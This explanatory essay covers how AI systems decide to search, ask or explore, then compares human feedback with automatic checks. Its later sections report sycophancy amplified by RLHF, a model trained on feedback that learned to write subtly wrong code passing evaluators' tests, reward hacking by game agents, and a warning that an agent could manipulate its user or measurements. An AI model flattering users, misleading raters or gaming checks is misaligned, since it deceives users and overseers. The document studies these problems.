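To look up the timetable, the model that gives the last Sunday train as 11:15 pm, with 40% confidence, would also need an action that could bring in the answer, such as a web search, and an objective, set by its training or instructions, that favors right answers over wrong ones. The improvement in the answer has to be worth the time and resources the search uses. Low confidence also has to make a search more likely, either through a rule written by a programmer or through a link the model learns.

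### What a search is worth

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 2. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected score of:

0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.10

If a search would raise its accuracy to 95%, the expected score becomes:

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85

The difference, 0.75 points, is the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first, before subtracting any penalty for learning it. The search is worth making if its penalty is less than 0.75 points.

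On an easier question, the model might already be right 95% of the time, and a search might raise this to 97%. The search then raises the expected score by only 0.06, from 0.85 to 0.91. If each search subtracts 0.10 from the score, the model should search on the harder question and answer the easier one from memory.

The value of looking something up also depends on the penalty for errors. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the expected score equals the accuracy, so going from 70% to 95% adds 0.25 instead of 0.75, a reduction of two thirds. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers this way.

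A model that may say "I don't know" can abstain and score 0. If it is right only half the time, answering has an expected score of −0.50, so without a search it should abstain. A search that raises its accuracy to 95% is then worth 0.85, the gain over abstaining, rather than 1.35, the gain over guessing.

All of this assumes that the model estimates its own accuracy correctly. If it is right 70% of the time but estimates 95%, it will value the search at about 0.06, less than the 0.10 penalty for searching, and skip it, though the search is really worth 0.75. An overconfident system searches too little even if its objective and arithmetic are sound.

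Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, applied the same reasoning to questions between people. In one of their scenarios, a customer asks a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender can recite the whole menu, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer is in the mood for. For each thing the customer might want, the model compares the bartender's best action without asking to the best action with full knowledge:

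expected regret = sum over goals of P(goal) × (best possible score for that goal − score of the chosen action)

Expected regret equals the value of perfect information, which is the most a question could be worth. Suppose the right short list scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and reciting everything scores 0.9 if the menu is short and 0.4 if it is long. The table gives the expected regret for these scores.

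| What the bartender knows | Short menu | Long menu |
|---|---|---|
| Customers want cocktails or soft drinks equally often | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 95% of customers want soft drinks | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Asking is clearly worthwhile only when the bartender is unsure and the menu is long. Reciting all of a short menu takes little effort and is safe.

In an online experiment, the choices of 125 people followed this pattern. Greater uncertainty made them ask more often when there were many drinks. When there were few, it had no clear effect on how often they asked, and they recited the full list more often instead.

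In another experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask or to act after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The average rating for asking was about 20 points higher, out of 100, with two closed cabinets than with one, and a third cabinet did not raise it further. When a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating rose by only about 4 points. The situations were imagined, but the results suggest that people use a cruder rule than the formula and tend to ask whenever there is any real doubt.

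### Systems designed to seek information

In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label or which measurements to take. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) uses the term for any system that looks for data instead of waiting to receive it. The programmer specifies how the program's uncertainty leads it to seek data, usually by having it estimate how much it would learn from each possible example and request the one with the highest estimate.

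Suppose a pump fails above some unknown temperature, and an engineer can test it at any of 1,000 temperatures. If a program always picks the middle of the range still in doubt, each test halves that range, and ten tests are enough to find the limit, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ten tests at random temperatures would leave about 170 temperatures in doubt on average.

The calculation gets harder when some measurements require more resources than others. A robot mapping air pollution could drive straight to the place where its map is least certain, but a longer route past several moderately uncertain places might teach it more for the same energy. Lopes and Montesano define the best plan as the one that produces the best map with the fewest resources. They note that finding it is generally intractable, so real systems use approximations.

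One common approximation is to request a label for whatever the program is least certain about. This can go wrong because the example the program is least certain about isn't always the one it would learn most from. If a photograph is so blurred that nobody can tell whether it shows a cat or a dog, the program will be very uncertain about it, but a person's guess at the label won't help it recognise other animals.

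Curiosity rewards have a more serious version of this problem. They are meant for systems that have no set task, or whose task offers rewards they would rarely find by chance. In a common design, the system predicts what will happen next and earns a reward equal to its prediction error, which encourages it to try things it doesn't yet understand.

Suppose a robot predicts whether a lever will open a door and whether a tossed coin will land heads, and receives the squared error of each prediction as a reward. At first, it gives both events a probability of 0.5 and receives 0.25 each time. The lever always opens the door, so the robot soon learns to predict this and its reward for the lever falls to zero. The reward for the coin stays at 0.25 per toss, because experience doesn't make the coin more predictable. A robot that maximises its reward will therefore stop using the lever and keep tossing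 the coin.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let a curious agent change the channel, which brought up an unpredictable picture. The agent then took far longer to learn to reach the goal.

One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The robot then gets a reward from the lever while it is learning how the lever works, but none from the coin, because it never gets better at predicting the coin. Lopes and Montesano describe a class of such measures, which check whether recent data has improved the system's learning. These measures are hard to use because small improvements are difficult to detect when the error fluctuates randomly.

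### Learning to search through reinforcement

Active learning and curiosity rewards have information seeking built in, so they can't show whether it would develop by itself. Language models trained with a search tool are a better test, because developers can reward the final answer and let the model learn through training when searching helps.

*Search-R1* (2025), by Bowen Jin and colleagues, is the best-known experiment. The model writes out its reasoning and can put a query between special markers at any point. A program then searches Wikipedia and inserts the passages it finds, and the model continues from there. The model receives a reward only if its final answer matches the correct one, and searching itself is neither rewarded nor penalized. The training update leaves out the retrieved passages, so the model doesn't learn to imitate search results.

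The model learned to search, and to search again when the first results weren't enough. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, Jin and colleagues reported a 41% relative improvement over methods that retrieve passages in a fixed way. This is good evidence that a reward for right answers can teach a model to seek information.

The result is weaker evidence that the behaviour came from the model's monitoring of its own errors. The researchers told the model in the prompt that it could search if it found that it lacked some knowledge, so they had stated the link between doubt and action in advance. Searching also carried no penalty, and the questions were mostly trivia that a small model often can't answer, so a model could do very well by searching every time, without predicting which questions it would get wrong.

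In the earlier example, suppose a search raises accuracy from 70% to 95% on the hard half of the questions and from 95% to 97% on the easy half. The table shows the average score for three ways of deciding when to search.

| When the model searches | Each search costs 0.20 | Searches are free |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Always | 0.680 | 0.880 |
| Only on hard questions | 0.750 | 0.850 |

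Even with a penalty of 0.20 per search, a model that always searches gets about three quarters of the possible gain. Training therefore rewards learning to search much more strongly than learning when to search. If there is no penalty, searching only when in doubt is a worse policy than always searching, and training on right answers alone will discourage it.

This may explain why later studies found so many needless searches. In *Search Wisely* (2025), Peilin Wu and colleagues report that 27.7% of one trained model's searches were unnecessary. They also found that models failed to search for information they needed. Both faults were linked to the models' uncertainty about what they knew. Wu and colleagues changed the training to reward a right answer only when the model had been confident in its decisions to search. Accuracy was then about 4% higher on average than with other strong methods.

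A more direct solution is to penalize searches during training. *OTC* (Hongru Wang et al., 2025) gave correct answers a higher reward when the model had used fewer tool calls. The number of calls fell by up to about 70% while accuracy stayed roughly the same. The models could evidently already tell many of the useless calls from the useful ones, but their earlier objective hadn't rewarded them for doing so.

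The opposite adjustment is also possible. In *R1-Searcher* (2025), Huatong Song and colleagues first rewarded a model for searching at all, whether or not its answer was right, and rewarded right answers only in a later stage. A model trained this way starts with a habit of searching that doesn't come from doubt, though the later rewards can refine it.

### Asking the user

A shopping program can learn a customer's shirt size by asking, but not by searching or reasoning more. Matsnev cites an argument that such cases blur the usual distinction between uncertainty that more information could remove and uncertainty that it couldn't. The program's uncertainty about the size is the first kind if it can ask the customer and the second if it can't.

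In puzzle experiments, Poelitz and colleagues tested whether models ask clarifying questions in practice. They gave three OpenAI models recorded turns in which a person had described a puzzle piece, and counted how often each model asked a clarifying question instead of placing a piece.

| Model | Asked when it saw pictures of the pieces | Asked when it had written descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
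| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

These are low rates for a task in which GPT-4.1 chose the wrong piece almost half the time. The newest model also asked less often than the one before it, so there is no steady trend towards more questions. When the models did ask, they almost always named the pieces they were confusing, which suggests they could ask useful questions.

The models were somewhat more likely to ask when they were uncertain. Poelitz and colleagues had each model divide its confidence among the 24 pieces and measured how widely it spread. All three models were more likely to hold back from placing a piece when their confidence was more spread out. The correlation between this spread and asking ranged from 0.18 to 0.39.

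But the spread of a model's confidence predicted its mistakes poorly. On the turns where the models placed a piece, it separated wrong choices from right ones with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that a model that expressed doubt whenever its uncertainty was above its median would flag 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones. With 50 wrong placements and 50 right ones, that is roughly 31 useful warnings and 22 false alarms, and random warnings would do almost as well.

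Part of the problem was that a model could shift its confidence to one wrong piece instead of spreading it across several. When the researchers replaced distinctive pieces with ones that resembled the target, the piece GPT-4.1 was most confident in changed in 38% of cases with pictures. In 79% of those cases, the new choice was one of the lookalikes, and the model was almost as confident in it as it had been in its earlier choice. Even a perfect rule for asking when in doubt would not prompt a model to ask a question in this state.

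GPT-5 targeted its questions somewhat better, at least with pictures. It asked on 22.3% of the turns where the model in the original recordings had chosen wrongly and on 11.1% of those where that model had chosen correctly. With written descriptions, the difference was too small to be reliable. Because the researchers replayed single turns, nobody answered the models' questions, so the results show when the models asked but not how much an answer would have helped.

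Matsnev's method uses the simplest form of built-in link, a fixed rule that decides for the model when to ask. If the model's stated doubt about the request reaches a threshold, the program replaces its next action with a request for clarification. The method recognised incomplete requests better than both comparison methods with all five models tested in the shopping tasks, and with four of the five in the household tasks. Such a rule can be very effective when the model's doubt is about the right thing, but an error in the doubt rating can trigger a needless question or prevent a necessary one. The rule also doesn't adjust for how serious a mistake would be, so it would interrupt a customer buying socks as readily as one buying a wedding dress.

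In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) train a model to ask the user for missing information. They create the training examples by giving a user's request to several language models and calculating the semantic entropy of the answers, which is high if the models interpret the request differently. A separate model checks whether the request lacks essential information, and another resolves any disagreement between the two signals.

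The system then writes several possible questions, simulates the user's reply to each, and has all the models answer again. The best question is the one that reduces the entropy most. Suppose five models respond to "Recommend a coffee shop" with answers that fall into groups of two, two and one. The entropy is:

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.05

If four of the five agree once the city is specified, the entropy falls to 0.50, so asking about the city gains 0.55. If specifying the user's budget leaves the groups unchanged, asking about it gains nothing. The final model trains on the selected questions, first by imitation and then by reinforcement. After that, it decides by itself whether to ask.

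This procedure saves people from having to label vague requests. But the entropy comes from other models' answers, so the trained model may learn only which kinds of request look vague, without using its own uncertainty. Models can also disagree because a question is difficult. Five models might give five different dates for an obscure battle, and the user who asked probably couldn't say which is right. The simulated replies should remove some of these cases, because no reply would make the models agree. The fall in entropy also gives a disagreement over the colour of the cups as much weight as one over the city, so it doesn't measure the value of information.

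### Early tests of exploration

An agent can also get information by trying things. A simple test is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. Each press may pay out and also gives the player information about that button, so the player must balance using the best button so far against learning more about the others.

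Suppose there are five buttons, one of which pays out 60% of the time and the others 40%. A player presses each once and from then on always chooses the one with the highest average. The best button fails on its first press 40% of the time. When that happens, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the others has paid out. The player will then never return to the best button, because its average is zero and the other's can never fall that low. This happens in about 35% of games:

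0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.35

Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave games like this to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). Most of the models explored poorly, often settling on one button early and never trying the best one again. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when it wrote out its reasoning and another program summarized its past results for it.

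### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known current test of exploration is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that the player receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions at each step. The player has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

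The scoring charges for every action. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the standard for each game is the second-best of ten people who had never played it before. The score for a level is:

(human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An agent that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Thinking does not lower the score, so a player scores much higher by choosing its experiments carefully than by trying everything.

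People solved all 135 games, while the best model at launch scored 0.37%, or 0.51% according to Zeng and colleagues. The table shows how the best score rose when all companies' models had to use ARC Prize's own setup.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
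| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The September result comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December result comes from a short news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and is best treated as provisional. Faisal also reports 70.3% for a newer version of Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the same setup.

Part of this rise reflects better exploration. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. It wrote the rules of each game as short logical statements and used them to plan its moves. More thinking also led to less trial and error. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. At the medium setting, it scored 38.6% and cost more, about $48,000, because it needed many more actions.

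Memory accounts for much of the rest. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with an alternative setup that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's new score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which would be a fivefold rise. The tripling in OpenAI's title fits better with the 13.3% that Zeng and colleagues report for Sol on the public games, which are easier for developers to study.

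Either way, the model's parameters hadn't changed. An agent that forgets why it pressed a button has to press it again, and the scoring penalizes the repeat as poor exploration. The same weakness appeared in the slot-machine games, where GPT-4 needed an outside summary of its results. According to Faisal, the 2026 competition's best-paper prize went to a method that keeps a complete record of what the model has seen and done and lets the model search it with code.

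Zeng and colleagues went further and built the link between error and action into the software around the model. Their system, Schema, makes a model write its theory of each game as a program that predicts what every action will do. The software compares these predictions with what has happened, and the model must revise its theory when they disagree. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored 99% on the public games. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives the official score for Opus 4.8 alone as 1.5%.

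The real effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. ARC Prize hasn't verified the result Zeng and colleagues reported, and the two scores come from different sets of games. Schema also used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Still, the improvement is so large that some of it must come from making the models test their theories, which they could have done without the software but mostly didn't.

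Training on similar games could be another reason for the rising scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize credits the model's 30.2% score to stronger reasoning, which allowed more independent exploration. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. A model that already knows the rules doesn't need to look for them, so a high score may partly come from needing to explore less rather than from exploring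 better.

These games also leave a player little choice about whether to explore, because they give no instructions or stated goal and the only way to make progress is to act and see what happens. By contrast, a model in the puzzle experiments by Poelitz and colleagues could always guess a piece and carry on as if nothing were wrong. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence that the best models can now seek information well when a task forces them to, but they provide little evidence about whether doubt would make the same models stop and check in an ordinary conversation.

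### How far each condition holds

A system needs some way to seek information, but having one explains very little of the difference between systems that seek it and systems that don't. GPT-4.1 could ask a question on every turn and did so on 3.5% of them. A system also has to retain what it finds, since Astra's results depended heavily on how much it could remember.

A system can learn to seek information even if its objective doesn't reward being right. Curiosity rewards make systems explore without rewarding any answer, and R1-Searcher began by rewarding searches themselves. The system needs an objective under which getting information increases its reward, and rewarding right answers is one good way to provide that. Such a reward works better in training than as an instruction. When researchers told leading models about the penalties for wrong answers on SimpleQA, the models became more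 cautious, but not nearly enough.

A good standard is that a system should seek information when it is worth more than the effort of getting it, but this doesn't predict when a system will search. Models trained with no penalty for searching look up things they already know, and overconfident models skip searches that would be well worth the effort. A system takes that effort into account only if its developers include it in the objective, as Wang and colleagues did, or in a rule.

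The link between doubt and action is the condition that fails most often. A model may be uncertain and guess anyway, which a threshold like Matsnev's can largely prevent. It may also be wrong without being uncertain, as GPT-4.1 was with its lookalike pieces, and then linking doubt to action can't help because there is no doubt to act on. Training can partly solve both problems by teaching a model to search whenever it gets a certain kind of question, such as one about train times. The model would then check the Sunday timetable even if it were completely sure about 11:15.

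## When should a system rely on human feedback, and when should it test things directly?

Suppose a café owner asks a language model to write a program that plans the staff rota. Running the program will show whether it crashes or leaves any shift empty, but someone has to ask the staff whether they would rather work two short shifts or one long one. The owner may also know from experience that the café fills up on the first warm Sunday of spring. Learning this by trial would mean leaving the café short of staff that day.

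People can report what they want and pass on experience that would be slow or costly to repeat. A test is usually better at showing what will happen, such as whether code runs or a prediction comes true. Some questions need both. For example, staff may say they want short shifts but change their minds after a week of them, so the best way to find out what they prefer might be to try short shifts and then ask.

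Developers use only a small part of the feedback people could give a system. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions. In one of its examples, a household robot's new owners show it where to put things away or comment on what it has just done. With language models, people mostly choose between two outputs, which Metz and colleagues consider a very limited form of feedback.

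Choices are popular partly because they are easy to give. Demonstrations take more effort, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a system that learns by imitating them has difficulty outperforming the demonstrator. People also don't always behave as they would want a machine to behave.

### From comparisons to a reward

In the usual method, a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

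P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73% and a lead of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, with the same kind of loss as next-token prediction:

loss = −log P(the choice the rater made)

Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the predictions. The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, each gap in score is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 90% of the time. But real raters may judge A and C on different grounds and prefer C, in which case no set of scores will fit all their choices.

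The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. Without a limit, this could push the model towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average score − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β determines how hard training pushes towards high scores. If training worked perfectly, the result would be:

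new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this result to show how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model.

### How a model learns to please its raters

Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks a question that assumes it. The starting model goes along with the mistake 30% of the time and corrects it the other 70%. Raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 55% of the time, so the reward model scores agreeing answers 0.2 and corrections 0. The table shows what happens as training optimizes more strongly for this reward.

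| β | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

Training has less effect when the starting model is confident. If that model had agreed with the user's mistake only 0.1% of the time, training with β = 10 would raise the rate to 0.7%. Users are therefore most likely to get flattery on questions where the starting model was unsure, which are also the questions where they most need an independent answer.

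Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and others, who analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected from human raters. The raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. According to Shapira and colleagues, this remained true after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it had made the model excessively flattering.

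Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

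The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the rest. Human feedback therefore favoured truthful answers on most of these questions. But these were factual questions with known answers, so the results may not apply to requests for an opinion on a business plan or a poem.

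Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a large part of the problem, the bias toward agreement should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. If the prediction holds, a developer could reduce the bias by using separate raters, but they would know less about what the user wanted.

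Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. In the Sydney example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the raters' bias and keep agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient penalty changes the trained model less than any other way to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They haven't tried it in practice, but a 2024 study by other researchers found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method requires a program that can recognise agreement, and a model might learn to agree in ways the program misses, such as mentioning only facts that support the user's view.

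A model can also win approval by making bad work look good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how accurately people judged a model's work before and after the model was trained on human feedback. In a programming task, the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed all of the evaluators' unit tests. Its programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually check for.

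The training was ordinary, and nobody had set out to reward deception. But raters can reward only what looks right to them, so the model could get as much reward for hiding an error as for fixing it. Kaufmann and colleagues also mention the risk that a system might influence its teachers to give feedback that is easier to satisfy.

### Rewards from an automatic check

With a verifiable reward, a program replaces the human rater. In the version that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the model puts its final answer in a marked place, and the program gives a reward of 1 if that answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 papers on the models DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3.

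Group relative policy optimization is a common way to train with such rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program compares the attempts. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

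A check of this kind can therefore improve a model only on tasks it already sometimes gets right. If the model never succeeds, it needs other help, such as an easier problem or a solution written by a person. This limit is one reason people dispute whether verifiable rewards add abilities or only draw out existing ones.

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews studies showing that base models can already check their work and go back to correct mistakes, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to do so. It also cites a finding that starting an answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites work suggesting that such training adds little new knowledge and mostly activates or rearranges what the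 base model can already do.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that a model can learn to do small parts of a task more reliably and then combine them into long solutions that the base model didn't produce. Researchers who hold this view cite cases where a model can solve more problems after training than before, even when it gets many attempts at each.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and has about a 12% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem 35% of the time and is almost certain to solve it at least once in 128 attempts. Before training, the model could already do each step, but it rarely got all ten right in one attempt. Whether this improvement counts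 as a new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

The base model's initial accuracy matters more in practice. If it had got each step right only 10% of the time, it would have solved the problem once in ten billion attempts. It would almost certainly never have been rewarded, so training on that problem would have achieved nothing.

A right answer doesn't prove that the model's written reasoning was sound. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests reasoning in two ways. It cuts the reasoning short to see whether the model's answer changes, and it gives the reasoning to another model to see whether that model can work out the answer. It finds that rewarding final answers isn't enough to ensure that the reasoning passes either test. A model could therefore do well on the automatic check even though its explanation misleads readers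 about how it reached the answer.

### Faulty checks

Suppose a developer tests a sorting program by checking only that its output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list will pass. If the developer also checks the length of the list, a program that returns the right number of zeros will pass. To rule out both programs, the developer also has to check that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

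Researchers call this kind of success reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues describe game-playing agents that leave a game early to avoid losing points and others that collect small rewards without ever reaching the goal. The rewards encouraged behavior that the designers didn't want. Such a problem can last a long time, as in the training run Verma described, where accuracy fell as the reward rose.

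Shapira and colleagues distinguish a faulty check from biased human feedback. A check that favours wrong answers is a specification error that the developer can correct. A reward model that favours agreement may accurately reflect what raters prefer, in which case fitting their choices more closely won't remove that bias.

A person still has to notice the error. In the experiment on misleading programs, the evaluators wrote the unit tests themselves, so the tests could miss errors they hadn't thought of.

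Automatic checks also cover a limited range of tasks. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) notes that they work well in mathematics and coding but are hard to extend to open-ended work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hybrid solution that runs the tests first and then has a learned judge assess qualities such as style or safety. For the café's rota, a program could check that every shift has enough people, and a learned judge could estimate whether the staff would like it. The judge could still be wrong or biased, but its errors would no longer affect the check for empty shifts.

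### The case for learning from experience

Some researchers think AI systems should depend much less on human data and judgement. Silver and Sutton, both well known for their work on reinforcement learning, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents will reach superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. According to The Decoder, Sutton argued in an earlier essay that the biggest advances in AI come from machines with a lot of computing power and little built-in knowledge.

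They think progress based only on human data is slowing, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). They also argue that a system trained only to reproduce what people know can't reliably discover anything beyond it. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and produced about 100 million more by working with a program that checks each step.

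Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of an action instead of an expert's opinion of it. A fitness assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. The user would still choose the goal and could say whether the results were satisfactory.

Rewarding an assistant for measured results, such as heart-rate readings, would remove one cause of flattery, because the reward wouldn't depend on agreeing with someone's opinions. But a resting heart rate isn't the same as fitness, and an assistant rewarded for low readings all day might learn to recommend staying in bed. Someone has to choose the measurements, and a bad choice, like a faulty unit test, rewards the wrong behavior.

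Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more serious objection in 2025. He argued that a powerful agent trained this way might find it easier to control the measurements, or the user, than to do what the user wanted. Silver and Sutton suggest that user feedback could correct a poor choice of reward, but this works only if users can recognise the problem and the agent can't influence what they say. The evidence that models learn to mislead their raters is a good reason to doubt that either condition will hold.

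Other replies have been less specific. Sans, in *Entry #3*, criticises the essay for speculative language and for dismissing serious difficulties. This criticism may be fair, but it doesn't address the argument that imitation alone can't go beyond what people know. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) agrees with the essay's general direction because a fixed dataset can describe only the past.

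In June 2025, Sutton compared language models with a baby exploring its toys. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports him saying that people can generate new knowledge through experience and that language models still can't. This now seems too strong, given the best models' scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But playing these games doesn't change a model's parameters, so Sutton's criticism is more convincing if it is about lasting learning.

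Training with verifiable rewards already does part of what Silver and Sutton propose. The model tries things and its parameters change according to the results. But people usually choose the problems and supply the answers or tests, so this training still depends heavily on human knowledge.

### A choice between asking and testing

Suppose a program that runs a greenhouse must choose between two plant feeds. The right choice is worth 20 and the wrong one nothing. The program can ask a gardener, which costs 1 and gives the right answer 80% of the time. Or it can try both feeds on a few plants, which costs 3 and gives the right answer 95% of the time. The trial may also carry a 2% chance of spreading a disease that does damage worth 100.

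| Option | Expected value of the decision | Cost | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the gardener | 0.80 × 20 = 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Run a harmless trial | 0.95 × 20 = 19 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| Run a trial with a 2% risk of disease | 0.95 × 20 = 19 | 3 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 14 |

A harmless trial is slightly better than asking, but the risk of disease makes asking the better choice. The two options are equally good when the risk is 1%, so the program needs a fairly accurate estimate of a rare event. That estimate is hard to get by testing, because the program would have to run many trials and might spread the disease. The gardener may already know that one of the feeds has caused problems.

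The more reliable source becomes more attractive as the value of the right choice rises. If that value were 100 instead of 20, the risky trial would have a net value of 90, compared with 79 for asking the gardener.

The program could also ask five gardeners and follow the majority. If each is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least three are right is:

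0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

Five opinions together are almost as reliable as the trial, but at a cost of 1 each they aren't worth collecting here, because their net value is about 13.8, compared with 15 for one opinion. If the right choice were worth 100, the net value would be about 89 for five opinions and 79 for one.

The gain disappears if the gardeners share an error. If all five learned about plant feed from the same book, they will be right or wrong together, so the majority is still right only 80% of the time. Five opinions then have a net value of 11. The same thing happens with copied web pages and with raters. A developer who hires 10,000 raters instead of 100 will measure their preference for agreement more precisely but won't remove it. Repeating a test doesn't help if every run uses the same broken thermometer.

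### Combining advice with exploration

A system that makes thousands of decisions can learn when to ask and when to try something for itself. In *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to find an object in a maze in a copy of the video game Minecraft. At each step, a part of the program called the arbiter chose among a random move, the move the agent's neural network rated highest, and the move an adviser recommended.

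Random moves were most common early in training. After that, the arbiter relied on the adviser more when the network's predictions were poor. Its formula set the chance of asking the adviser at 100% when the network's loss was the highest so far, and at about 30% when the loss had fallen to a hundredth of that. The arbiter also relied less on an adviser who often disagreed with the network.

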